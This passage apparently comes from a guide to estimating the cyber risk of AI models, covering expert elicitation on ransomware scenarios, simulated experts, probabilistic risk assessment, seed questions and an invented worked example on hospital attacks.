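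The indicators were two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Each expert estimated the scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving ranges and reasons for the 50 estimates. The panel followed the IDEA protocol.

They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI tasks became harder.

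Some of the experts' disagreements were about how criminals work, and a test of a model's hacking ability can't settle them. Several experts thought AI wouldn't bring in many new attackers, because the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is being accepted. One gang had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available code. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that was good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

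Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should usually have given wider ranges, unless they knew something the others didn't. The researchers measured how well each expert allowed for this disagreement using a correlation, where 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened with distance from the average. Individual experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The correlation doesn't measure whether their estimates were right.

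Two experts seem to have made plain mistakes. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. A form could flag both answers automatically, but the analyst should ask about them before changing them. A value below the baseline isn't always an error, because an AI tool that gives bad advice could make an attacker less successful.

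### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity experts. They also had it rate the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the panel's. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

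Those differences grow when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower than the human experts', their total would be 0.3³, or about 3%, of the human figure. The gap in the study was smaller, but the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could still be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, because there was no outcome to compare them with.

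In two of the other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI would make attacks less damaging overall. One reason they gave was that AI tools might mislead attackers. Another cause was arithmetic. For quantities, the researchers calculated the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers ranges from 1 to 100, with a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 23.5. If a rater expects AI to raise the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 5 to 20, the mean falls to about 12. The expected risk therefore falls even though the rater predicted more attackers. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Human staff could make the same mistake, so an analyst should compare both the best estimates and the ranges with and without AI.

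Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The comparison is still useful to a developer because it shows that two panels can agree closely on each step's chance of success and still differ greatly on the total.

### Methods from nuclear power and aerospace

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use *probabilistic risk assessment*. They divide a plant into parts, estimate how often each part fails and calculate how failures could combine to cause an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't transfer directly to AI. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never listed. The paper compares an AI system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

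The assessment starts with the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these features to possible harms, and also work backwards from the harms. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

Because past data are scarce, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of giving exact figures. This avoids false precision but can exaggerate small differences. Suppose the bands are 0.1–1% and 1–10%. Raising an estimate from 0.9% to 1.1% moves it into the higher band, and a reader who takes the geometric midpoint of each band will think the risk has gone from about 0.3% to 3%. Assessors can prevent this by recording their best estimate next to the band.

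### What the methods can't yet do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who discussed these methods. One problem is that most current calculations treat the steps of an attack as independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating every relationship quickly becomes impractical as factors are added, because five factors have ten pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45.

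Treating the steps of an attack as independent can make the total risk estimate too low. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the raters think a model is equally likely to be good or bad at both. If it is good, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it is bad, 10%. Each step therefore has an average success rate of 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The correct figure is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%. In the ransomware study, researchers reduced this problem by asking experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded.

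The workshop's participants also pointed out that most calculations describe one attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders adapt to each other within days. The chosen scenarios cover only part of what could go wrong, so the total risk across them may be better read as a lower bound. A developer's estimate can therefore be too high for the scenarios it covers and still too low for the model as a whole.

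Extra detail doesn't necessarily help when evidence is scarce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same general approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons and finds too little evidence on biological weapons to support a numerical limit. In such cases a developer should say it has no usable estimate, because a made-up number would be harder to question.

Jackson and colleagues call it circular to use language models as simulated experts on the danger of similar language models. If a company's model underrates what such models can do, it may also underrate its own danger. Asking it to play five experts won't remove an error that all five share.

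### Seed questions for an AI developer

A seed question for a developer's staff should have an answer that none of them knows yet but that will be known soon. Independent raters should answer it too. If both groups overestimate by the same amount, accountability is unlikely to be the reason.

The easiest seed questions are about unpublished evaluations. Before an outside laboratory tests a new model, the developer's staff and the outsiders can both forecast its score. A developer could collect dozens of answers in a year, enough to show whether its staff expect too much or too little of their models. The staff may know more than the outsiders about the model's training, so more accurate forecasts wouldn't by themselves show better judgement.

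But someone can be good at predicting test scores and bad at predicting harm. Forecasters erred in opposite directions on AI progress and on the laboratory trial. Staff also have less reason to overestimate a test score, since nobody will hold an inquiry if their prediction is too low. An analyst who used errors in test score predictions to correct estimates of harm could make those estimates worse.

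*Uplift trials* address the question more directly because they measure what people achieve with and without a model. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such trials, and think this may be the clearest check on their method. If staff forecast the success rates both with and without the model, the results would show whether they misjudge how hard the task is or how much the model helps.

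The laboratory trial had too few successes to refute a prediction that language models would double the success rate. Volunteers also differ from criminals, who may have more time, money and patience. A trial can test a developer's estimate of uplift, but it can't show how many people will attempt an attack.

*Incident counts* are closest to real harm. Staff could forecast how many ransomware attacks security companies will record in the next quarter. In one of the cyber scenarios, once AI models can solve nearly all of BountyBench, criminals carry out many more attacks in which they both steal and lock a victim's files. Murray and colleagues think the increase would be large enough for security companies to notice.

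If the increase doesn't appear, that counts against the estimate but doesn't show which part was wrong. AI models and criminal methods are both changing, and the developer's safeguards may have prevented some attacks. Jackson and colleagues add that victims and companies report incidents selectively, sources disagree about the damage, and databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI was involved. Forecasts of incident counts can show whether staff overestimate common crimes, but not whether they overestimate how much their own model contributes.

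### A worked example

This example and all its figures are invented. A company wants to release a model that writes software and has to estimate how many extra ransomware attacks on hospitals the model would cause.

The first step is to define the harm, in this case an attack that closes a hospital's emergency department for at least 24 hours, in one country, within 12 months of the release. A single definition is simple, but it leaves out milder and worse outcomes. Saeri and colleagues avoided this by describing several levels of severity and asking experts to divide their probability across those levels.

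Five staff members and five independent raters then estimate three quantities separately. They assume that the planned safeguards are in place and that the same attackers would have tried anyway. The table shows each group's median answers.

| | Staff | Independent raters | Staff ÷ independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which attackers use the model | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
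| Increase in that rate from using the model | 300% | 50% | 6 |
| Extra successful attacks in the year | 0.36 | 0.05 | 7.2 |

The staff's total is 40 × 0.003 × 3 = 0.36 extra attacks a year, or about one every three years. The independent raters' total is 50 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, or about one every 20 years.

**Finding the gap.** The ratios in the last column multiply to 7.2. Their natural logarithms are −0.22 for the attempts, 0.41 for the success rate and 1.79 for the uplift, which add up to 1.97, so the uplift accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap. (In the cyber study, the researchers used the same calculation to find which factors contributed most to the increase in risk.) The analyst checks whether both groups understood the uplift question in the same way and finds that they did.

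**Correcting the uplift.** The staff and the independent raters had both forecast the results of ten earlier uplift trials on hacking tasks, before anyone told the staff about a possible correction. AI raised the success rate in every trial. The staff's forecasts were too high in nine of the ten, and were typically twice the measured increase (95% interval: 1.3 to 3.1 times). The independent raters' forecasts were typically 1.1 times the measured increase (interval: 0.7 to 1.7), so there is no good reason to correct them.

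The analyst halves the staff's estimate of uplift from 300% to 150%, which lowers their total to 0.18. The staff had also overestimated their models' scores on most of 30 coding tests, but the analyst makes no further correction for that. Those scores don't show whether the staff's figures for attempts or for success without the model are too high.

**Stating the range.** The two totals are now 0.18 and 0.05. The analyst can't tell which is better, so she takes the square root of their product, which is about 0.095. The scatter in the ten trials suggests, with 90% confidence, that the true uplift is within a factor of three of the corrected estimate. The raters gave similar ranges for the other two quantities.

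If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total could be wrong by a factor of e^(√3 × ln 3), or about 6.7. That gives a 90% range of 0.014 to 0.64 extra attacks. With lognormal errors, the mean is about 0.19, twice the median.

The errors may not be independent. If the model turns out to be more useful than anyone expected, more criminals will probably use it, so the estimates of attempts and uplift would both be too low. In the extreme case where all three errors always move together, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27.

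**Adding the margin.** The company decided in advance not to release a model expected to cause more than 0.2 extra attacks a year. The mean of 0.19 is just under that limit. The board chooses to plan for 0.5 instead, because patients could die and the range may be too narrow. It therefore delays the release until the safeguards are stronger.

| Entry | Extra attacks in the year |
|---|---|
| Staff, as given | 0.36 |
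| Staff, after halving the uplift | 0.18 |
| Independent raters | 0.05 |
| Combined median | 0.095 |
| Combined mean | 0.19 |
| 90% range, if errors are independent | 0.014 to 0.64 |
| Planning figure, chosen by the board | 0.5 |

Anyone who thinks the delay is unjustified can see that the board's margin caused it, not the staff's estimate. Without the correction, the combined mean would have been about 0.26, so the staff's original figure would have blocked the release even with no margin.

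### Signs that the exercise has failed

Some failures are visible in the figures, and others only in how people produced or used them:

- The raters give the same uplift for a weak model and a strong one, or a value below the baseline that nobody can explain.
- A small change in one uncertain factor reverses the decision. The raters then need better evidence about that factor, and a more detailed calculation won't help.
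- The staff's total lands just below the company's limit, and the notes show that they revised a step after seeing the total.
- The analyst corrects a step for which there are no seed data, or corrects only the figures that look too high.
- The final figure relies on simulated experts that nobody has compared with people or outcomes.
- The organisation that helped the developer produce the estimate also audits it. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants warned against this conflict of interest.
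- The company keeps using the figure after the facts have changed. Participants suggested updating estimates when a much more capable model appears, a new kind of attack comes to light or an important assumption turns out to be wrong. In the example, the company would have to repeat the exercise if it gave the model access to new tools, even if the 12 months weren't over.
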